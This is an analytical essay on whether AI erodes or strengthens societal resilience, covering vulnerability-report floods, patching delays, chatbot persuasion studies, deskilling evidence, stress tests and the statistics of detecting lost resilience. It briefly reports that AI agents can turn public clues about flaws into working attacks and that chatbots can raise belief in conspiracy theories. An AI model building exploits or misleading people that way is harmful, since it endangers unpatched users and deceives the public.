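AI can use up the capacity for repair that it is supposed to increase, because sorting good vulnerability reports from bad ones takes scarce expert time. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. OpenSSL, whose software encrypts much of the world's internet traffic, received about nine security reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and now receives as many as 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*. Only about one in ten of the past year's vulnerability reports led to a published vulnerability. Google stopped accepting reports to its open-source reward programme in October 2026 after a surge in invalid ones, many apparently written with AI, according to TechRadar's *In open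 source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem*.

A fix also does nothing until users install it. *AI makes finding open source flaws easier* (Kumari, 2026) cites a study in which flaws in third-party components had a half-life of 358 days. If they were fixed at a steady rate, 94 percent would remain after a month. Attackers may need much less time to exploit a flaw. *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (InfoQ, 2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack. Publishing a fix may therefore endanger users who are slow to install it.

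The search for flaws may still have done more good than harm. Attackers with similar models would probably have found many of the same flaws, and VulnCheck knows of attacks using only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities it credits Anthropic with finding. Anthropic expects software to become much safer eventually, after a risky period in which flaws are found faster than they are fixed. That seems a fair reading of the evidence, but nobody knows how long this period will last.

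### Outbreaks and medicines

Disease surveillance has the same problem of slow follow-up. On 30 December 2019, HealthMap, an automated system at Boston Children's Hospital, sent an alert about unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan but rated its seriousness only 3 out of 5. ProMED, a network of human experts, issued a more detailed warning about half an hour later. China locked down Wuhan more than three weeks later. Faster detection would have helped only if officials had acted on it.

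AI may also help to design treatments. In 2025, Kyle Swanson and colleagues reported in *Nature* that a team of AI agents had designed 92 nanobodies, small proteins that can attach to a virus. Two of them bound better to newer variants of the COVID-19 virus in laboratory tests. But Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, and testing and production took up nearly all of the eleven months before American regulators authorised it. AI would have to shorten those steps to make a large difference in a similar pandemic, although faster design could matter more for a disease that scientists understand less well.

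The resilience chapter of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes earlier detection and faster medical research as plausible benefits of AI. It also cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

### Conversations, mediation and government

AI can correct the kind of false beliefs that Kasirzadeh worries it will spread. In a 2024 experiment in *Science*, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and discuss it with a chatbot. The chatbot responded to each person's evidence over three rounds. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average relative to a control group that discussed an unrelated subject, and the effect had not faded two months later. A professional fact-checker judged 99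 percent of a sample of the chatbot's claims to be true.

In a follow-up, the chatbot lost its effect when the researchers told it to persuade without facts. This is encouraging because it suggests that people were responding to evidence and not just to fluent text. But in a 2026 preprint, Costello and other colleagues had a chatbot argue either for or against a conspiracy theory with 2,724 Americans who were unsure about it. The chatbot was about as effective at raising belief as at lowering it. Telling it to use only accurate information made it much less able to mislead people, and a later corrective conversation reversed the increase in belief.

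True claims therefore have an advantage if developers insist on accuracy, but a propagandist would not insist on it. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI can out-persuade expert humans, and that ability helps whoever uses the system. Propagandists also have an easier task outside the laboratory, because they can send messages to people who never asked for them, whereas a conspiracy believer has to agree to a long conversation with a chatbot that disagrees.

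AI may also help opposed groups agree. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an AI mediator with more than 5,000 people in Britain and published the results in *Science* in 2024. Small groups wrote down their opinions on divisive questions such as immigration. The system drafted statements the whole group might accept, then revised them in response to members' criticism. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about 8 percentage points. The human mediators were other participants, so the study does not show that AI can replace professional mediators. It also gives no evidence that the agreement would last through an election campaign.

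About 20,000 British civil servants tried Microsoft's AI assistant in late 2024 and estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day. A separate evaluation at the Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive. Even real savings would add to resilience only if a department kept some of the time in reserve. Twenty-six minutes is about 6 percent of a normal working day. If a department instead cut its staff by 6 percent, it would save money but be no better prepared for an emergency.

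### Resilience as the main policy

These uses of AI are part of a broader strategy that *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls adaptation, which means reducing the harm that a given AI capability causes once it is available. The paper distinguishes this from attempts to control which AI systems exist and who can use them. For example, to limit the harm from fraudulent emails meant to steal its secrets, a company can make staff addresses harder to find, train staff to recognise fraud, and plant false documents so that a successful thief learns less. The paper defines resilience as the capacity to keep identifying such risks, choosing responses and checking whether they work, which is close to adaptive resilience.

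They argue that restrictions will become harder to enforce as AI gets cheaper. Training GPT-3 cost an estimated 4.6 million dollars or more in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. Narayanan and Kapoor add that restrictions are brittle, because if safety depends on only a few actors having powerful AI, one leaked model or cheaper training method can defeat it. They would rather spread defences across society by protecting the free press, requiring reports of AI accidents and helping defenders adopt AI.

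Most of these measures would be useful even if Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong about the future of AI. The main exception is the open release of powerful models, which they support because it gives more defenders access and prevents dependence on a few companies. However, they admit it could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

The two strategies can also support each other, since Glasswing is a restriction meant to give defenders a head start. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that early access can help, but think restrictions give defenders a few months at most. That may be enough for Mozilla, but not for health care, which takes an average of 491 days to fix a flaw, compared with 60 to 90 days in other sectors, according to an official quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*.

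Kapoor and Narayanan recognise this danger. They accept that slow adoption does not hold attackers back, and name schools, hospitals and power grids among the poorly defended. They also explain that governments neglect resilience because it takes legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. This difficulty is a serious weakness in their proposal, because the governments that most need resilience may be the least able to build it.

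Lack of funding is another obstacle. Bengio and colleagues point out that the benefits of resilience are spread so widely that no single company or agency has enough reason to pay for it. Britain's AI Security Institute awarded up to 4 million pounds in grants for protecting societal systems, while private investment in generative AI was 33.9 billion dollars in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged 25 billion dollars to causes that include resilience to AI, but resilience may get only part of it.

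Help from AI also tends to reach rich organisations first. One security firm told Cybersecurity Dive that a company can spend 50,000 dollars or more searching its software with a commercial model and find little of value, although the tools from DARPA's contest are much cheaper. Suppose 100 hospitals each have a 5 percent yearly risk of a serious cyberattack. AI defences cut the risk to 1 percent at the 80 richest, and attackers turn to the other 20, where it rises to 15 percent. The expected number of attacks across all 100 falls from 5 to 3.8 a year, but the risk triples at the hospitals least able to cope.

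### Better daily performance, weaker fallback skills

Even help that works can reduce resilience if people lose the ability to manage without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A 2023 review by Cesare Hassan and colleagues combined 21 randomised trials and found that doctors detected at least one adenoma in 44 percent of patients when they used AI and in 36 percent when they did not.

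Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) then studied how 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI after the centres had begun using it for some examinations. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of patients in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4 percent of the patients they examined without it in the three months afterwards.

The fall is worrying, but deskilling may not explain all of it. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed. They also found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients when using AI, which was lower than their earlier rate without it. Since AI normally improves detection, a heavier workload or a different mix of patients may have lowered both figures. A stronger test would randomly assign some doctors to work with AI for several months, then compare how all the doctors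 perform without it.

Randomised experiments on learning give clearer results. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 mostly junior programmers learn an unfamiliar set of programming tools. Those with an AI assistant scored 50 percent on a test afterwards, compared with 67 percent for those without, and were not significantly faster at the work. People never learning a skill may be a bigger long-term problem than experts losing one. An experienced doctor can probably regain a rusty skill with practice, but if newer doctors never learn it, a hospital may have nobody who can teach it once the older doctors retire.

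A benefits office shows how such dependence affects the different kinds of resilience. Suppose it receives 900 claims a week and its staff can handle 1,000, so a backlog of 500 takes five weeks to clear. If the backlog exceeds 3,000, staff start to quit and the office stops functioning. With AI, the staff can handle 1,400 claims a week and clear the same backlog in one week, so engineering resilience has improved fivefold.

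After some years, however, the staff can handle only 600 claims a week without AI. If the AI fails, the backlog grows by 300 a week and the office stops functioning after ten weeks. If the outage comes from a cyberattack that also brings in 2,000 extra claims, the office stops functioning after little more than three weeks. No AI outage could have harmed the office before it adopted AI, so its ecological resilience to an AI failure has fallen, although it recovers from ordinary surges faster than ever.

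Managers could easily miss the change, because the office copes well in ordinary weeks. As long as the AI keeps working, the office can also survive a surge of claims at least as well as before. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, count AI-driven threat prediction as a sign of a country's capacity to adapt. They measure the capacity to cope immediately after a shock separately, which is sensible because a country could lose some of that capacity while becoming better at adapting. The danger is greater if many organisations rely on the same model, because if it failed they would all need their fallback skills at once and could not lend one another staff.

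Relying on AI need not weaken people's ability to work without it. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran an experiment with nearly 1,000 Turkish secondary-school pupils practising mathematics. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better in practice than those without AI, but 17 percent worse in a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave teacher-designed hints improved practice results by 127 percent and largely avoided the harm to exam results.

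Some skills also last better than others. In a 2014 study of 16 airline pilots, Stephen Casner and colleagues found that their manual flying had held up fairly well despite years of automation, but many struggled to keep track of their position and to recognise faulty instruments. Training without AI may therefore help most if it focuses on judgement. It would have a drawback even when nothing goes wrong, because doctors who examine patients without AI to stay in practice will miss some growths that the AI would have found.

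## Measuring a loss of resilience caused by AI

The Polish doctors found fewer growths when working without AI after their centres had adopted it, but a heavier workload could explain part of the decline. It is similarly hard to show that AI is weakening a whole society, because debt or war could also make a country less resilient. Even if AI slowed every hospital's recovery from computer failures, none of them would necessarily be near collapse. Researchers therefore need to establish separately whether resilience has fallen, whether AI is the cause, and whether a threshold is near.

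### Counting a society's capacities

Gandhi and colleagues designed the Societal Capacity Assessment Framework to measure how well a country could withstand harm from AI. An assessor defines the qualities that matter, then chooses observable facts, called indicators, to stand in for them. The table shows one indicator for each of the framework's three categories, from a trial that applied the framework to the risk of cyberattacks in Australia.

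| Category | What it covers | Indicator | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Background conditions that make harm more likely | Businesses reporting cyberattacks | 30.5%, against an OECD average of 19.5% |
| Coping capacity | Resources for responding immediately after a shock | Software developers on GitHub, as a proxy for security staff | 1.8 million, 19th in the world |
| Adaptive capacity | Longer-term measures that reduce future harm | Government bodies meeting required security practices | 15% |

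The framework also uses the idea, from development studies, that resilience depends on six kinds of assets, or *capitals*: human, social, financial, natural, physical and political. A trained nurse is human capital, for example, and neighbours who help one another are social capital. The prototype covers the capitals only partly. It has no indicator for trust between citizens, which Kasirzadeh expects AI to damage.

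The trial showed how thin the data are. Australia ranks in the top tier of one international cybersecurity index, although only 15 percent of its government bodies met the required practices. One entry is a B-minus for the national plan for chemical and biological incidents, given by "CLAUDE", presumably Anthropic's chatbot. Gandhi and colleagues gave Australia no overall score and found its figures hard to interpret without an ideal level of resilience or comparable figures for other countries.

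The bigger problem for the accumulative hypothesis is that the trial describes one moment, while erosion happens over time. Repeating the trial every year would help, but a country's rating could rise as its government adopted AI for cybersecurity, even if staff were forgetting how to work without AI. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that later versions could cover over-reliance on AI and lost skills.

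### How preparedness scores fared in the pandemic

A country can have every resource on a list and still use them badly in a crisis. Many of the Australian health figures come from the Global Health Security Index, which rates how well countries can prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. It was published in October 2019, just before COVID-19, and gave the United States the highest score. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) found that countries' scores did not correlate with how fast they detected and responded to the virus, or with their deaths from it.

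*The Global Health Security Index* (Goldschmidt, 2022) compared preparedness with deaths per person in Britain and the major EU countries during the COVID-19 pandemic. Early on, better-prepared countries had more deaths per person, with a correlation of 0.52. The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that better-prepared countries had fewer deaths per person.

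Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023), in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, argue that the indices initially failed partly because countries with good disease surveillance also count their dead more completely. They cite a study that corrected for undercounting and population age and found that higher preparedness scores were associated with fewer deaths.

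But the index may mostly have been distinguishing rich countries from poorer ones. In *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that higher scores went with lower excess mortality across 59 countries in 2020 and 2021. When they analysed advanced and emerging economies separately, the link was no longer statistically significant in most years. An index that can barely rank similar countries is unlikely to detect a small loss of resilience in one of them.

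Stoto and colleagues argue that the scores leave out political leadership and trust, without which a country may not use the capacity it has. They defend the index as a way to find gaps, such as a missing vaccine stockpile, and say it was not designed to predict outcomes. That defence is fair, but it implies that a high score is weak evidence of resilience. In the study they cite, the component that best predicted deaths was the "risk environment", which includes government effectiveness and public confidence. If AI damaged either of these, a count of laboratories and emergency plans would not show the damage.

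Newer indices of AI governance have the same limitation. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) records whether countries have relevant policies, but not whether the policies work. Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, adapt Gandhi's framework to companies that supply AI agents. They applied 16 indicators to 21 public documents from Microsoft. Coverage was strongest where safety also served the business, as with security products, and weaker on emergency shutdown, compensation for people harmed and disclosure of incidents. They stress that they measured Microsoft's disclosures and could not check its conduct. The most useful next step would be to test, as they suggest, whether companies that score well have fewer or milder incidents.

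### Timing recoveries and testing to failure

Researchers could measure resilience more directly by comparing how long institutions take to recover from similar shocks. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted Australian banks, airlines, police and media. If a similar failure struck in 2029, researchers could check whether each service took longer to recover than it did in 2024.

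Anyone measuring resilience by recovery time would have to choose carefully what counts as normal. Bengio and colleagues recount that after Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights stayed delayed because staff couldn't get to work by road or rail. Someone who timed only the reopening would have overestimated the city's resilience. To compare recovery times, the shocks must also be alike in size, season and warning given, which is rare for large disasters but common for minor computer failures.

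Recovery times measure engineering resilience. To learn how large a shock an institution can survive, researchers need something closer to bank stress tests, in which a regulator imagines a severe recession, estimates what each bank would lose, and checks whether it would have enough capital left. Vredenburgh takes these tests as a model for measuring how vulnerable social systems are to AI.

Regulators also use *reverse* stress tests, which start from a failure and identify the smallest shock that could cause it. These come closest to measuring ecological resilience. The benefits office that came to depend on AI receives 900 claims a week and stops functioning when its backlog exceeds 3,000. A yearly drill could measure how many claims the staff can handle without AI, which determines how long an outage the office would survive. If they can handle 1,000 a week, the office would survive an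 outage of any length. At 800 a week it would last 30 weeks, at 700 it would last 15, and at 600 it would last 10. Managers would see the decline years before a real outage exposed it.

Stress tests can also help find a threshold if they simulate a large enough shock. With staff who can handle 600 claims, outages of three, six and nine weeks would leave backlogs of 900, 1,800 and 2,700 claims. The damage would look proportional to the length of the outage, and only a test of a longer outage would reveal the threshold.

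A stress test can only show resilience to the scenario it uses. Ireland's two largest banks passed a European stress test in July 2010, and four months later the country needed an international rescue. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, passed the 2011 test and needed rescuing within three months.

Social systems are harder to stress-test than banks, because few have anything as countable as capital. Hospitals, payment systems and election offices do have spare staff, backup equipment and deadlines, so a tester can calculate when they would fail. Stress tests work much less well for the beliefs a society depends on, such as trust in its courts, because nobody can run a drill in which a country temporarily loses that trust.

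### Why the surveys are too short

For trust and similar attitudes, researchers have to rely on surveys, where slower recovery should appear as rising autocorrelation. In the earlier model, the correlation between one year's reading and the next is 0.27 halfway to the threshold and 0.59 close to it. An analyst could try to detect this rise by comparing an early window of readings with a later one.

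According to *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (2023), the variance of an estimated autocorrelation ρ from n readings is about (1 − ρ²)/n. With 30 readings in each window, the standard error of the difference is

√[(1 − 0.27²)/30 + (1 − 0.59²)/30] ≈ 0.23

A difference usually has to be about twice its standard error to count as statistically significant. The rise of 0.32 is only 1.4 times its standard error, so chance could easily produce it.

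| Readings in each window | Standard error of the difference | Chance of detecting the rise |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.23 | 29% |
| 60 | 0.16 | 50% |
| 120 | 0.115 | 80% |

With yearly surveys, two windows of 120 readings each would take 240 years. The General Social Survey, the source of the American trust figures since 1972, has had fewer than 40 rounds.

Surveying more often helps less than the number of readings suggests. Ten years of monthly surveys would also give 120 readings, but readings from neighbouring months are similar even in a resilient society. As resilience fell, the correlation from one month to the next would rise only from 0.90 to 0.96, with a standard error of 0.05, so the analyst would probably miss it. When a disturbance takes a year to fade, detecting a loss of resilience takes many years of observation, however frequent the surveys.

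Real surveys also have sampling error. If 34 percent of people trust others, a poll of 1,500 will typically miss the true figure by about 1.2 percentage points. If real trust also fluctuates by about that much, half of the measured variance is sampling error, and both measured correlations fall by half. Detecting the rise would then take several hundred readings per window.

Filling in missing years of data can even create a false alarm. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, warn that interpolation adds artificial autocorrelation. The General Social Survey was nearly annual until 1994 and has usually taken place every two years since. An analyst who interpolated the missing years could mistake the added autocorrelation for a sign that American trust has been recovering more slowly since the mid-1990s.

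Combining several measures may help detect a loss of resilience. In the simulations of *Probabilistic multivariate early warning signals* (2022), detection improved when more of the measured variables were affected and when records were longer. But some signals appeared only under a few combinations of the analyst's settings.

A weak signal can be worth acting on. Boettiger and colleagues point out that the acceptable number of false alarms depends on how harmful they are compared with a missed collapse. In the earlier example, where an alarm was right about 8 percent of the time, responding makes sense if it does less than 8 percent of the harm it would prevent when the alarm is right. A yearly drill in working without AI could easily meet that standard, but a national ban on AI would need much stronger evidence.

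### Separating AI from other causes

If trust fell and recovered more slowly after 2022, it would be hard to tell whether AI was the cause. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but the same period brought high inflation, the end of the COVID-19 emergency and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. We cannot observe the same world without AI, and countries that adopt AI slowly also differ from faster adopters in wealth, language and government.

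AI's effect on resilience is easier to estimate when similar places adopt it at different times. Suppose the time needed to recover from computer failures rises from 10 hours to 16 at hospitals that adopt AI early, and from 10 hours to 12 at hospitals still waiting for it. The estimated effect of AI is the difference between the two increases, or 4 hours. This assumes that both groups would have changed equally without AI. The estimate would be misleading if, for example, the early adopters had also cut their technical staff, so the method works best when something arbitrary, such as a lottery or a delivery schedule, determines which hospitals get AI first.

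Such a comparison also solves much of the sample-size problem. If the change in recovery time typically varies by 10 hours from one hospital to another, researchers would need about 100 hospitals in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. They can learn more by tracking many institutions for five years than by running one national survey for two centuries. The comparison would miss any harm that AI did to both groups equally, such as a general loss of confidence in medicine.

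Bans and outages offer another way to measure lost resilience, because they remove AI suddenly. In March 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for four weeks after an order from the data protection authority. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the coding output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools to bypass the ban also rose, so some of them may have recovered by regaining access to AI.

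That result measures how much people depended on AI at one point, a few months after ChatGPT's release. Repeated measurements would be more informative. If each later outage of similar length caused a larger or longer loss of output, that would be good evidence that fallback skills were fading.

### What researchers learned from Facebook

Social media has had a twenty-year head start on chatbots, so research on it gives some idea of how much researchers can hope to learn about chatbots' effects. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and reached other American colleges in stages. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared colleges that already had Facebook with colleges still waiting for it. Facebook worsened an index of students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about a fifth of the estimated effect of losing a job.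 A student with average mental health would end up worse off than about 53 percent of students without Facebook.

This is some of the best causal evidence about social media, and it took 18 years to appear. It concerns students and an early version of Facebook, before most people had smartphones. By the time Facebook was large enough to affect national politics, almost no comparison group remained.

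Facebook's political effects are still in dispute. In 2018, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid a random group of Americans to leave Facebook for four weeks and found that their views on political issues became less polarized. Allcott also worked on a larger, six-week experiment before the 2020 election, which found almost no effect on polarization. Both experiments removed individuals from Facebook while the people around them stayed on it. Neither could show what American politics would be like if Facebook had never existed, which is the comparison needed to judge Facebook's effect on society's resilience.

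Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that judging each AI response separately in safety tests is a similar mistake. Every post in a feed can be acceptable while the feed as a whole narrows what someone sees, and the same could happen over months of conversations with a chatbot. They also warn that averages can hide harm. In one study of teenagers, social media use was associated with better momentary well-being for some, worse for others, and little or no difference for the rest.

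Li and colleagues are cautious about inferring causation. They describe a four-week experiment that assigned people to different kinds of chatbot conversation and found that the assigned kind had no significant effect. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but they may have used it more because they were already struggling. Li and colleagues recommend longer studies that vary one feature at a time, such as the chatbot's memory.

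Their use of "accumulative risk" is broader than Kasirzadeh's, since it requires neither a threshold nor a collapse. Social media is a better precedent for their idea than for hers. It shows that a widely used technology can cause small harms that take years to measure, but nobody has shown that those harms brought any society closer to a tipping point.

### What governments and institutes monitor

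Governments and institutes now collect much more information about AI, but most of it is about what AI can do, who uses it and what goes wrong. METR and the UK AI Security Institute measure AI systems' abilities, and the US Census Bureau tracks adoption by businesses. The OECD gathers reports of AI incidents from the news. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services.

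Companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed an EU code of practice that commits them to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. Full enforcement was due in mid-2026. Bengio and colleagues thought in February that it was too early to judge the code's effect on resilience.

Incident counts are useful for assessing Kasirzadeh's first premise, that AI repeatedly harms several subsystems, but they are easy to misread. If recorded incidents rise from 20 to 45 while the share of incidents that are reported rises from 20 to 30 percent, the true number has grown by only half, from 100 to 150, although the recorded number has more than doubled. Incident counts are also weak evidence about resilience, because a society could suffer more incidents yet recover from each one faster.

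No government appears to publish a regular measure of how quickly institutions recover from AI failures, or how well they work without AI. A simple improvement would be for every incident report to record when the service failed, when it returned to normal, and whether staff could do the work by hand in the meantime. These records would help only if people used them, and Gandhi and colleagues found no documented use of AI incident databases by the Australian government.

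Monitoring people's beliefs and habits is riskier. Li and colleagues note that detecting a harmful pattern may require access to private conversations, and they want limits on what data companies collect and how long companies keep it. A government could easily damage social trust by reading its citizens' chats, even if it did so to protect that trust.

### Observations that would settle more of the argument

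Researchers could decide in advance what they would accept as evidence. The following results would count in favour of erosion caused by AI:

- Institutions that adopted AI early take longer to recover from ordinary failures than similar ones that adopted it later, and the gap grows with time.
- In yearly stress tests, the smallest shock that would stop an institution from functioning keeps shrinking, and shrinks fastest where reliance on AI is greatest.
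- Weakness spreads, so that courts or hospitals recover more slowly when AI damages a service they depend on, even if they use little AI themselves.

Showing that a threshold exists would take more evidence than showing a loss of resilience. Damage in stress tests would have to rise abruptly once shocks exceeded some size, or an institution would have to stay impaired after the AI-related pressure ended, even with the money and staff that were once enough.

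Steady or improving recovery times, including during drills without AI, would count against the hypothesis. So would equal declines among early and late adopters, which would suggest another cause. The hypothesis would also be less likely if institutions weakened at first and then recovered as people learned to handle the new problems, as many past populations in the radiocarbon study seem to have done.

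A finding of no effect would be weak evidence unless the study was large enough to detect one. With 20 hospitals in each group instead of 100, the comparison described earlier would miss the 4-hour effect about three times in four. The comparison also needs hospitals that have not yet adopted AI, and their number is falling.
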